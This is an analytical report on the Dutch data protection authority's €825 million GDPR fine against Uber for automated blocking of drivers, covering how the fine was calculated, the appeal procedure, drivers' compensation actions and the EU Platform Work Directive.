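The AP's case concerns drivers in Europe, but the maximum fine depends on the worldwide turnover of the whole Uber group, including food delivery and rides in the United States. The GDPR takes its concept of an "undertaking" from competition law, where the term means an economic unit that can consist of several companies. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) allow regulators to presume that a parent company controls a subsidiary if it owns all or almost all of the shares, though the company can present evidence that the subsidiary acts independently. In its 2024 decision, the AP treated Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc. as one undertaking because the American company indirectly owns all of the Dutch one.

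In February 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed in *ILVA* (C-383/23) that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, which can be a corporate group. ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer within a larger group, had kept former customers' data for too long, and a Danish court had considered only the retailer's own turnover when it set the fine. The Court of Justice added that the undertaking's real economic capacity also matters when a regulator or court checks whether a fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The regulator still has to justify the actual amount by the factors in Article 83.

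Uber would find it harder than ILVA to object to the use of group turnover, because the AP also fined the American parent directly. The parent and Uber B.V. had jointly decided how to use the drivers' data.

The ceiling depends on turnover in 2025, even though the conduct ended in 2022. Article 83 refers to the "preceding" financial year, which the guidelines interpret as the year before the regulator's final decision, following the Court of Justice's competition judgments. In competition law, such a ceiling is meant to keep fines within what a company can be expected to pay, which depends on its size when the authority fines it.

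Uber grew quickly in the meantime. It reported revenue of about $17.5 billion for 2021, or roughly €14.8 billion at that year's average exchange rate. The table applies the same percentages to turnover in three years. The 2023 turnover comes from the AP's decision on the €290 million fine.

| Year of turnover | Turnover | Ceiling at 4% | Fine at 1.85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €14.8 billion | €592 million | €274 million |
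| 2023 | €34.2 billion | €1,369 million | €635 million |
| 2025 | €44.5 billion | €1,780 million | €825 million |

If the law had based the maximum fine on Uber's 2021 turnover, €825 million would have exceeded it by more than €230 million. A fine set at the same percentage of turnover as the actual one would have been about a third as large. The pandemic was still reducing travel in 2021, so the difference would be smaller for a more normal year.

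The rule also meant that the long procedure increased Uber's fine. At the same percentage, a fine based on 2023 turnover would have been about €190 million lower. Uber can fairly complain that it did not decide when the AP finished. But a fine of €274 million would have been little more than two days of Uber's 2025 revenue, and the same rule would lower the fine for a company that shrank during an investigation.

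### How regulators calculate a fine

The European Data Protection Board gives regulators a five-step method for calculating fines. It wants them to use the same starting points but does not expect identical fines for similar cases, and a regulator can still choose any amount up to the ceiling. The AP followed these steps in 2024 and probably did so again in 2026, but it has not published its new calculation. It has disclosed the turnover and the ceiling, and Sterling reports that it told Reuters it had calculated the fine as a fraction of turnover in 2025.

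The AP first had to decide how many separate acts it was punishing. If several infringements arise from the same or linked uses of data, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the most serious one. The guidelines give the example of a data broker that unlawfully builds profiles of people and decides not to tell them, which they treat as one act that breaks several rules. By that reasoning, Uber's automated blocks and its failure to inform drivers about them probably count as one act too.

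It is less clear whether the blocks for suspected fraud and those for low ratings are also linked, because the software used different data for different purposes. If they are separate, each could have its own ceiling. The €825 million total is below even a single ceiling, so it is within the limit either way, but whether the blocks are linked could still affect how the AP arrived at the amount. PPC Land reports that the AP has not divided the fine between its findings on automated decisions and those on information.

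The next step is to set a starting amount, which depends mainly on whether the regulator rates the infringement's seriousness as low, medium or high. With a ceiling of €1.78 billion, the ranges for Uber are:

- low: up to €178 million (0–10% of the ceiling)
- medium: €178 million to €356 million (10–20%)
- high: €356 million to €1.78 billion (20–100%)

The AP has not disclosed its rating or starting amount. If it calculated a single fine, it almost certainly rated the infringement high, because otherwise it would have had to more than double the starting amount for aggravating factors. If it added several fines together, some could have started in the medium range.

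Several of the guidelines' criteria support a high rating. A regulator can give more weight to an infringement if the company used the data to evaluate people or to make decisions that harmed them, and if it had much more power than they did. The use of data also counts for more when it is central to the company's business, and deciding who may drive is central to Uber's. The infringement also lasted longer than the one in the €290 million case, which covered about two years and four months. The conduct in this case spans 2018 to 2022. Because the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the infringement lasted at most a little over four and a half years, though the public summaries do not give exact dates for each type of block.

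The number of people blocked, the damage they suffered and the kinds of data involved could support a lower fine. Passenger ratings are much less sensitive than the criminal and health records in the €290 million case, although the guidelines give location data special weight because spreading it can cause immediate harm.

A regulator also needs to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice that the AP applied to Uber in 2024, it is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know it was breaking the GDPR. Uber could argue that nobody could tell in 2018 whether a short suspension "similarly significantly" affected a driver. It made a similar objection about unclear law in the data transfer case, and the AP replied that lawmakers sometimes have to use general terms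 because they cannot foresee every way a company might harm the interests they want to protect. Uber's argument would be stronger for short suspensions than for permanent deactivations, because the European guidelines of 2017 already treated the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect.

A company's size also affects the starting amount, mainly for small firms. In one of the guidelines' examples, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sold sensitive data. The ordinary range for a highly serious infringement would start at €4 million, eight times the app's annual revenue. The regulator therefore uses only 0.25% of the starting amount, which reduces €4 million to €10,000. Companies with a turnover above €500 million get no reduction because their maximum fine already rises with their size.

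### Aggravating and mitigating factors

In the third step, the regulator raises or lowers the starting amount based on the remaining factors in Article 83. It may count each factor only once, so it cannot use the length of the infringement both to justify a high rating and to raise the amount in this step.

Uber's earlier fines are an obvious reason to consider increasing this one. Under the guidelines, a previous infringement counts if a regulator established it before issuing the draft decision in the new case, and it should weigh more if it concerned the same subject. The €10 million fine of December 2023 concerned information for drivers, which is close to the subject of the new finding under Article 13.

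However, Uber had stopped the automated blocks by the time the AP fined it €10 million for poor information. Continuing them after that fine would have been a much better reason for an increase. The AP also did not use the €10 million fine as an aggravating factor when it imposed the €290 million fine in July 2024. The only remaining factor it considered relevant in that case was that it had learned of the infringement through complaints, which it treated as neutral.

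Uber's decision to end the practice could count in its favour. Under the guidelines, a company gets more credit if it limits the damage before it learns of an investigation. Neither side has published when Uber learned that the AP was investigating the automated blocks, or exactly when Uber stopped them, so it is unclear whether Uber could claim the extra credit.

The AP could also have considered what Uber saved by not employing people to review each block. Uber probably saved very little on permanent deactivations for low ratings, if its figure for 2021 is typical. Reviewing every suspected fraud could have cost far more, depending on how many warnings the software produced.

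### The final check

In the fourth step, the regulator confirms that the fine does not exceed the ceiling. In the fifth, it asks whether the total is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it if necessary. It may reduce a fine that would destroy a company's economic viability, but only in exceptional circumstances and with detailed financial evidence. Uber would have difficulty qualifying for such a reduction because the fine is about a week of its revenue.

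In 2024 Uber made a different argument to the AP, that reporting a fine to the New York Stock Exchange could considerably affect its share price. The AP accepted that there might be some effect, but Uber had not shown that it would be large enough to make the fine disproportionate. This seems right, because otherwise a listed company could expect a lower fine than a private company that did the same thing.

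Uber also objected in 2024 that it had not been able to comment on the amount in advance. The AP answered that Dutch law did not require this and that Uber could challenge the amount afterwards. It is unclear whether the AP followed the same procedure in 2026.

The full decision should answer many of these questions. Under the guidelines, regulators have to explain at least how they assessed the seriousness of the infringement, which turnover they used, and which aggravating and mitigating factors they applied. They do not have to disclose the exact starting amount or how much each factor changed the fine, so readers may not be able to reproduce the calculation even from the full text.

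### Dividing the fine by 126

Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate, in part because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The €824,990,000 fine works out to about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds absurdly high for the loss of access to an app.

The calculation is misleading because it compares the fine for the whole case with one type of block in one year. It also treats the fine as compensation. The money would go to the state, and the fine is meant to punish the infringement and discourage others, so a driver's loss is only one of the factors in the amount.

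The European guidelines count people who were "potentially affected" as well as those whom the infringement harmed. In one example, hospital staff kept access to patient files after moving to another department. The hospital could identify only 16 times staff had used this access. The regulator in the example still considers the 20,000 files open to the wrong people, and even all 95,000 files, because the weakness was part of the system. On that approach, the AP could consider all the roughly 120,000 drivers it had counted as active in Europe in the €10 million case. Dividing the €825 million fine by that number gives about €6,900 per driver.

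That figure is not a good measure of the harm either. A driver whose rating never came near the threshold and whose trips never looked suspicious was subject to the same software, but did not receive a decision that Article 22 covers. The case for counting every driver is much stronger for the failure to provide information, because if Uber told drivers too little about its automated decisions, it failed all of them, including those it never blocked. The hospital example is also rated medium, so a risk to many people does not automatically make an infringement highly serious.

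Uber's objection is therefore weaker without its most striking number, but it still has some force. The guidelines treat the level of damage separately from the number of people involved, and allow regulators to compare the number harmed with the total number exposed. If the software permanently removed about one driver in a thousand each year and most fraud suspensions lasted less than an hour, the infringement would be less serious than if thousands of drivers had lost several days' income. The AP has published no total, so a court will need at least a reasonable estimate of how many drivers were affected to judge the amount of the fine.

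Uber could also cite the AP's 2024 decision. The AP set that fine near the bottom of the high range, partly because of the number of drivers affected and because the infringement had ended. The infringement in the new case has also ended, but the fine is 46% of the ceiling, compared with 21% in 2024. If the AP calculated the new fine as a single amount with no adjustments, the starting point was about a third of the way up the high range.

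The new fine could reasonably be higher. Sending a driver's data to an American server puts privacy at risk but lets the driver keep working, while a blocked account immediately stops the driver's income from Uber. The new case also covers a longer period and two kinds of infringement. These differences justify a larger share of the ceiling, but it is hard to tell from the published material why the share should be more than twice as large. The high range for Uber spans more than €1.4 billion, and the guidelines offer little help in choosing a point within it beyond the general rule that worse infringements should start higher.

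### How much is needed to deter

The main argument for a very large fine is that Uber and other platforms would treat a smaller one as a business expense. The guidelines distinguish between deterring the same company from repeating a violation and deterring others. Uber has already ended the practice, so deterring other platforms probably matters more here. A regulator may increase a fine that it considers too low to deter, but the AP has not disclosed whether it did.

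Deterrence depends on the chance of a fine as well as its size. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a platform saves €5 million a year for five years by letting software block drivers without review. If it has a one in 20 chance of being fined, the fine must exceed €500 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. If the platform saves €1 million a year, the fine only has to exceed €100 million. The case for €825 million therefore depends heavily on how much automation saves and how likely regulators are to act.

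According to PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. The chance of a fine was surely higher for a large platform facing a complaint from more than 170 drivers, since the percentage includes many minor cases. Even so, fines are rare enough that a small one would probably deter few companies.

If the AP raised Uber's fine because regulators seldom catch other companies, Uber would be paying partly for weak enforcement elsewhere. Under the guidelines, deterrence is a legitimate aim, but the fine must still match the gravity of the infringement and must not exceed what is necessary. A high fine is therefore easier to defend for permanently removing drivers without review than for suspending them for half an hour.

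### Comparison with other GDPR fines

Only Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 is larger than Uber's. A court has sent Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon back to the regulator, but that fine was smaller than Uber's, so the outcome cannot change Uber's place. The ranking still held in early October 2026. The Irish regulator's €403 million fine on Google, which the EDPB reported on 23 September, is less than half of Uber's.

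The AP's previous record was its €290 million fine on Uber, which Enforcement Tracker ranked seventh among 3,039 GDPR fines before the new decision. The new fine is about 2.8 times as large, partly because Uber's turnover rose by 30% between 2023 and 2025. If the AP had again chosen about 21% of the ceiling, the new fine would have been around €377 million. The remaining €448 million or so is there because the AP chose a higher percentage of the ceiling.

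Uber's fine was smaller than Meta's in euros but considerably larger relative to turnover. Meta reported revenue of about $117 billion (roughly €111 billion) for 2022, so its fine was about 1.1% of turnover. Amazon's fine was about 0.2% of its 2020 revenue of $386 billion.

This comparison helps Uber somewhat, because Meta's infringement affected far more people. But Meta's case concerned the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States, which did not cut off anyone's income. Both the Irish and the Luxembourg fines also predate the final version of the guidelines. They help show how large Uber's fine is, but are less useful for deciding what it should have been.

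National authorities issued €1,145,760,374 in GDPR fines in 2025, according to PPC Land, and Uber's fine equals about 72% of that. However, annual totals depend heavily on a few very large cases, and Meta's fine alone exceeded the 2025 total. PPC Land also reports that the Netherlands imposed €353.4 million in 42 enforcement actions in 2025. This looks like a total for several years, since Enforcement Tracker lists only 43 Dutch fines altogether, including the €290 million fine from 2024.

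## The appeal and the drivers' claims for compensation

Uber has appealed the €825 million fine, but in the Netherlands an "appeal" can mean several procedures. A company normally files an objection with the regulator first, then goes to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court. Drivers who want compensation have to go through the civil courts instead.

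### The Dutch route for contesting a fine

Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a company has six weeks to object to a fine. The AP must then reconsider its decision, including the facts, the legal reasoning and the amount. It can withdraw, lower or keep the fine. The AP is reviewing its own work, which is a weakness, but Uber can use this stage to submit evidence, such as records of how long each suspension lasted. If Uber asks to skip the stage and the AP agrees, the case goes straight to court.

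If the AP sent its decision on 17 August 2026, the period for objecting ended on 28 September. The AP then has six weeks to decide on an objection, or twelve if an advisory committee is involved, and it can add another six. The maximum of eighteen weeks would end on about 1 February 2027. The AP can take longer if Uber agrees, which seems likely in a case of this size.

Uber B.V. has its seat in Amsterdam, so the next stage would be the Amsterdam District Court. That court also heard the drivers' lawsuits, but its administrative judges would handle this case. They assess for themselves whether a fine is proportionate, and if they annul it, they must decide what fine, if any, should replace it. The court could therefore reduce the fine from €825 million to €400 million, for example, without sending the case back to the AP. Dutch judges can also lower a fine because the proceedings took unreasonably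 long.

Either side can then appeal to the Council of State, whose ruling is final in the Netherlands. Both courts can refer questions about the GDPR to the Court of Justice. The Council of State generally has to do so if its ruling depends on an unclear point of EU law. An obvious question to refer is whether suspending a driver for an hour or two "similarly significantly affects" that driver. The Court of Justice would interpret the phrase, and the Dutch court would apply that interpretation to Uber's suspensions.

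An older Dutch case gives an idea of how long this can take. In December 2019 the AP fined the national tennis association, the KNLTB, €525,000 for selling members' data to sponsors. The Amsterdam District Court referred questions to the Court of Justice in September 2022 and received the answers in October 2024, nearly five years after the fine. The case then still had to return to Amsterdam.

Uber's appeals could take several years, according to Newman. If the objection took one year and each court took 18 months, the final ruling would come in the second half of 2030. A reference to the Court of Justice could delay it until 2032, a decade after the conduct ended.

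### Where Uber's three challenges stand

On 21 August, Sterling reported that Uber would appeal. On 8 October, the EDPB confirmed that Uber had appealed and that there was no final court decision. Neither specified what stage the appeal had reached. Under the normal procedure, Uber would be at the objection stage, in which the AP reconsiders its own decision. There were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026.

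Uber's challenges to its two earlier fines over drivers' data were also still open in August, according to the AP's account in PPC Land. The AP had imposed the first fine, of €10 million, two years and eight months earlier, and the second, of €290 million, just over two years earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that Uber called the second decision flawed and unjustified. PPC Land's timeline describes Uber as "objecting" to the first fine and "appealing" the second, but this may be loose wording and not mean that the cases are at different stages.

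The AP has fined Uber four times, for a total of €1,125,590,000. Uber is contesting all of it except the €600,000 from 2018. If the AP raised the latest fine because of the infringements behind the €10 million fine, and a court later finds that Uber did not commit them, Uber could ask for the latest fine to be reduced.

### Whether Uber has to pay in the meantime

Uber does not have to pay the fine at least until the district court has ruled, because an objection or appeal suspends a fine under Article 38 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR.

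In a British dispute over value added tax, Uber paid assessments of about $1.8 billion so that it could proceed with its appeal, according to *Note 14* in its 2025 annual report. The company records the payments as money it expects to get back.

Under the American accounting rules that Uber follows, a company records a liability for a fine before paying it if a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. At the end of 2025, Uber had recorded $2.1 billion for all its legal, regulatory and non-income tax matters. The note in its accounts mentions "data and privacy claims" but does not name the Dutch cases, so it is unclear whether the total included anything for the €290 million fine. The new €825 million fine, about $966 million, equals 46% of that total.

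Uber filed its third-quarter results with the US securities regulator on 4 November 2026. *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), an automated summary of the filing by secwatch.observer, does not mention the fine. This is weak evidence of whether Uber has set money aside for it, because a short summary can easily leave out a legal charge. The summary lists operating income of $1.4 billion and net income of $512 million for the quarter. The fine equals about 69% of the quarter's operating income, a large amount but one Uber could afford.

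### Amazon's case in Luxembourg

Sterling notes that European regulators' largest fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals. The most important recent example under the GDPR is the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026.

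Amazon lost on most of the substantive issues. According to the CNPD (2026), the court agreed that Amazon could not justify its use of people's data by its "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, and that it had informed people inadequately. The court did not need to rule on the order to change Amazon's practices because Amazon had already complied.

The fine was overturned because the CNPD had not properly examined whether Amazon had acted intentionally or negligently, a requirement that the Court of Justice clarified only after the CNPD's decision. The CNPD must now consider whether Amazon was negligent and whether to impose a new fine. The CNPD has an interest in stressing the parts of the judgment it won, but PPC Land (2026) also reports that the court confirmed several violations. PPC Land reports that the fine was overturned on three separate arguments, none of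 which was that Amazon had complied with the law.

Uber will probably struggle to win the same way. The CNPD made its decision in 2021, before the Court of Justice had clarified the test, while the AP had known the clarified test for more than two years and had already applied it to Uber in 2024. Uber would have to show that the AP misapplied the test, or find another flaw. The missing number of affected drivers looks like a more promising argument.

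A win for Uber would also have different consequences from Amazon's. Amazon's case went back to the regulator, so almost five years after the original decision nobody knew whether Amazon would pay anything. If a Dutch court annulled Uber's fine, it would have to set the amount itself, which should at least avoid a second decision by the AP.

### Is 40% of the total in doubt?

A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines, or about €2.8 billion, had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

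A few large cases account for most of it. Meta is contesting its €1.2 billion fine, and Amazon's €746 million fine is back with the regulator. Uber's two earlier fines in the drivers' case add €300 million. In 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because the Italian authority lacked jurisdiction. Together these fines come to €2.26 billion, or 32% of the total. Including TikTok's €530 million Irish fine from 2025, which the company said it would appeal, would raise the share to 39%. The estimate is therefore plausible, and could be low if other large challenges were pending at the time.

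The 40% share is still a poor guide to Uber's chances. The two annulled fines on this list make up only about 11% of the €7.1 billion, and companies may still lose the cases over the other fines on the list. The percentage also depends heavily on individual fines. Adding Uber's new fine to both the contested amount and the total would raise the share to about 46%, even though no court would have ruled on it.

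A better estimate would compare the original fines with what the companies finally had to pay, using only cases that the courts have finished. It would still be of limited use for Uber, because Amazon and OpenAI won on grounds that have little to do with whether software blocked drivers.

### Why the drivers get none of the fine

If the fine becomes final, the money will go to the Dutch state budget. InternetUA's *У Нідерландах Uber оштрафували на €825 мільйонів за порушення прав водіїв* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on the Dutch broadcaster NOS, puts the fine at about €45 per resident of the Netherlands. The French drivers whose complaints started the case will receive none of it, because the AP can punish a company but cannot order it to compensate people.

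Drivers must claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers anyone who suffers damage from an infringement. The damage can be financial or non-material, such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that claimants must show actual damage and that the infringement caused it, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

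Suppose software suspends a driver for three days. The driver normally takes in €150 a day and spends €30 of it on fuel, and so loses €360. If the driver earns €200 after costs from another app during the suspension, the loss falls to €160. Many drivers would not sue a multinational for that amount. A permanently deactivated driver could claim far more, but would have to prove how long the loss lasted and what other work was available.

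Causation is likely to be the hardest part of the drivers' claims. The infringement was the absence of a human decision, so Uber could argue that an employee would have blocked the same driver anyway. This argument is strong against a driver who faked trips but much weaker against one who took a detour around a closed road, because a competent reviewer should have spotted the mistake. The AP did not need to distinguish between these drivers to fine Uber, but a civil court would have to do so before awarding lost income.

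Some claims may also be too late. Dutch law normally gives people five years to claim damages, from when they learn of the damage and who is liable. Uber could argue that a driver blocked in 2019 knew both immediately. The driver could reply that Uber had never explained that software made the decision, so drivers could not have known they had a claim. The AP's finding that Uber informed drivers poorly would support that reply.

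Since 2020, Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code has allowed a foundation or association to seek damages for a whole group, so small claims can be combined. The court first checks, among other things, the organisation's governance, its funding and whether it represents enough of the group. If the case goes ahead, group members who live in the Netherlands are included unless they opt out, while those abroad normally have to opt in.

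### The action over pay and ride allocation

Stichting WIE International, a non-profit foundation, is suing Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc. under this law. It shares the initials WIE with Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers in the earlier Amsterdam lawsuits. The undated extract from its summons defines the group as everyone who has completed at least one ride through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The court may choose a different starting date.

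The foundation makes three claims:

- Uber's software decides what drivers earn per ride and who gets which ride, without human involvement and without a valid exception under Article 22.
- Uber trains its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a legal basis and tells drivers too little about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards from 6 August 2021 to 27 November 2023.

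The claim about transfers has the most direct support from a regulator, because the AP fined Uber €290 million for the same conduct over the same period. But the fine does not show how much damage the transfers caused. A driver whose data was stored on an American server may have lost no income, and would then need to show some other harm.

The claim about pay and rides relies on the same article as the new €825 million fine but concerns different decisions. The foundation does not ask for compensation for blocked accounts. If software suspended a driver for a week in 2021, the driver could join the group because of rides completed before or after the suspension, but the action does not seek the income lost that week. A driver whom Uber permanently deactivated in 2019 is outside the group.

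The AP's decision helps the foundation only indirectly. It shows that a regulator is willing to apply Article 22 strictly to a platform, but a single low fare affects a driver much less than losing their account. The foundation will have to persuade the court to consider the combined effect of thousands of decisions on a driver's income. The Amsterdam appeal court's 2023 judgment on access to data is more useful because it required Uber to explain how it matched drivers with rides and set prices.

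Besides damages, the foundation wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training, and to destroy the personal data used for them. Complying with these demands could cost Uber more than the compensation. A platform can have employees review a few hundred deactivations, but it can hardly have them approve every fare. Uber would have to rely on an exception in Article 22 or change how it sets pay.

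The foundation also seeks non-material damages for what it describes as permanent surveillance at work and for drivers' uncertainty about their income. It further claims the amount by which Uber unjustly enriched itself at the drivers' expense or, failing that, Uber's profits from the conduct. That would spare drivers some of the difficulty of proving individual losses, but the court would still have to work out how much of Uber's profit came from unlawful use of their data.

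### What Oxera's estimates measure

The foundation hired the economic consultancy Oxera, which made preliminary estimates of the lost income for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Oxera used records of completed rides that the foundation had obtained through data access requests.

| Dataset | Drivers earning less per hour | Average fall in income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |
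| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 |

For a Dutch driver who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, €7,508 is about €4 an hour, which would be a serious loss for most drivers. But the average appears to cover only those who earned less, and they were a minority (48%) in the Dutch dataset. In a group of 1,000 drivers with the same split, 480 would have lost a total of €3.6 million a year. The extract does not show how the other 520 would have fared, but if each had gained €7,000, the group as a whole would have roughly broken even.

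The drivers in the dataset may not be typical either. Drivers whose income has fallen have more reason to request their data, which would make losses look more common than they are. The extract doesn't give the number of drivers or the periods Oxera compared, and it has no estimates for the other five countries.

Hourly income could have fallen because Uber's software offered lower fares or because more drivers were competing for the same passengers. To separate the two, Oxera would have to estimate what drivers would have earned in the same market without the disputed software. The foundation blames automated decision-making for the loss, and Uber will presumably commission its own economists to dispute that. Until the court has tested a full report, the estimates are best read as one side's opening claim.

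### PersonalData.io's planned action

The Swiss association PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation, its founder Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Sterling in August 2026. It is probably separate from the case brought by the foundation WIE International, because the foundation's extract does not mention PersonalData.io and the foundation seeks nothing for deactivation, the subject of the fine that Dehaye was responding to. Neither organisation has publicly confirmed that the actions are separate, and there were no reports by early December that PersonalData.io had filed its action.

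A claim by PersonalData.io about blocked accounts would cover what the foundation's action leaves out. The GDPR would allow it to sue in a Dutch court, because Uber B.V. is in Amsterdam, or in a court where the drivers live. In the Netherlands, once a collective action enters the public register, other organisations normally have three months to file a competing claim over the same events, and the court then chooses a lead representative. PersonalData.io could argue that blocked accounts and low fares are different events, so its claim should proceed separately.

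PersonalData.io would also have to decide whether to wait for the outcome of Uber's appeal. The AP's findings would be much stronger evidence once the Dutch courts had upheld them, but that could take until 2030 or later. Suing earlier would reduce the risk that drivers' claims expire, but PersonalData.io might then have to prove for itself that no employee reviewed the blocks.

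## How the rules are changing for platforms and automated decisions

The AP judged Uber under the GDPR for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Lawmakers have since adopted or proposed four sets of rules for similar conduct, and they differ sharply on whether software may block a driver. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to make that decision. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make automated decisions easier to justify. The EU's AI Act regulates some of the software. The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22.

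### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for companies that organise people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to manage it. These include ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Under Article 10(5), the closest match to the Uber case, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a driver's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the driver as much. If the AP is right about the facts, all the blocks it described would break this rule, whether Uber's software imposed them for suspected fraud or low ratings.

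The rule also removes most of the arguments Uber could make under the GDPR. Article 10(5) applies to suspensions however small their effect, and the directive's recitals define a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account. A half-hour block would therefore need a human decision. The article also has no exception for decisions necessary for a contract, and recital 39 rules out drivers' consent as a basis for using their data.

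There is no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs somebody on duty to suspend the driver. Uber can manage that, but it is a burden for a delivery firm with a few dozen couriers. Software could send the report straight to the person on call, as long as that person makes the decision.

The directive is less clear about how much that person has to do. Staff who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This would have helped the staff at the Polish job centres. But these requirements cover staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, and the directive does not expressly extend them to an employee who approves suspensions. A platform could argue that 12 seconds and a click are enough for a human decision. A regulator would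 probably reject that argument because it would make the rule nearly worthless, but no court has yet decided the point.

### What a platform must tell drivers

Under Article 9, a platform must explain its automated systems in writing by the driver's first working day. The explanation must cover the main factors the systems consider, their relative importance, how the driver's own behaviour affects decisions, and the grounds for blocking an account. The platform must also tell drivers about changes that affect their working conditions before making them.

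Article 9's requirement to disclose the "main" factors is more specific than the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". For instance, a platform that checks for fraud would have to tell every driver that it looks at detours and abandoned trips and gives more weight to detours. In 2023, three drivers had to go to the Amsterdam appeal court to get this kind of information from Uber. Article 9 has no exception for trade secrets, but the word "main" leaves a platform some room to withhold the exact point at which its software raises a warning.

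Article 11 covers individual decisions. The platform must give the driver written reasons for a block by the day it takes effect, and provide a contact person to discuss the facts with. The driver can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

These duties apply to decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made. In the Amsterdam case, driver 3 received no explanation of the fraud software because Uber had held an interview first. But under the directive, a platform must explain what the software contributed even after careful human review.

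The deadlines for replying to a driver and correcting a decision do not fit together well. If a platform wrongly blocks a driver on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply. But if the block infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it by 15 March, two weeks after the original decision. If it can no longer correct the decision, it must offer compensation. National courts may have to work out how the two deadlines relate.

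A quick review matters if platforms often block people by mistake. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey suggests that mistaken blocks are more than occasional, but it relies on workers' own accounts and covers a place with different laws, so it cannot fill in the missing error rate for Uber in Europe.

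The directive could also make such errors easier to count. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through them, and share the results with workers' representatives. Drivers and authorities can also ask for the results. If Uber had carried out such evaluations from 2018 to 2022, there might now be a better figure than 126 drivers in one year.

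Drivers also gain the right to take their ratings to another platform. A driver with thousands of good reviews on Uber could have Uber send those reviews directly to a competitor, which might make a permanent block somewhat less damaging.

### Whether self-employed drivers are covered

Most of these rules cover drivers whether or not they are employees. The directive's data protection provisions, including Articles 9 and 10, apply to everyone who works through a platform. Only employees get the rights on health and safety and on consultation through workers' representatives.

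Article 11(5) of the directive makes an exception for drivers who are "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. They do not get the directive's rights to written reasons and a review, but the regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints. A business user is roughly a trader who reaches consumers through an online intermediary, which seems to fit a self-employed driver well.

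Uber's drivers may still fall outside the exception. The 2019 regulation covers intermediaries that provide an "information society service". In 2017, the Court of Justice held that Uber's service in Spain, which connected non-professional drivers with passengers, was a transport service. By that reasoning, drivers whose work Uber controls closely would not be business users. An app that only passes ride requests to licensed taxi drivers could be treated differently. Even if the exception applied, Article 10(5) would still require a person to decide on the block.

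The directive also makes it easier for drivers to claim employee status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship and the platform has to prove otherwise. The presumption applies only from 2 December 2026, so drivers cannot rely on it for earlier periods.

### Four countries met the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the 2 December deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries a day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania.

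Neither the Netherlands nor France was on the list. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had already said the law would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If Uber's software blocked a driver's account in Paris or Amsterdam in early December 2026, the driver could not sue Uber on the basis of Article 10(5) alone. The driver would still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and argue over whether the block had a significant effect and whether an exception applied.

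On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but this is slow. In March 2025, the Court fined Germany €34 million for its late law on protecting whistle-blowers, more than three years after the deadline for that law.

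Late laws may also be weaker than drivers hope. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The directive bars governments from using it to justify lowering existing protection, but someone may have to go to court to enforce that.

### The Dutch draft and drivers in other countries

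The Dutch government published its draft law on 29 June 2026 and closed the consultation on 24 August, according to Eurofound's *Netherlands* (2026), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work. The draft, *Wet platformwerk* (2026), copies the rule that only a person may restrict, suspend or terminate an account. It sets no start date, and the Dutch parliament still has to approve it.

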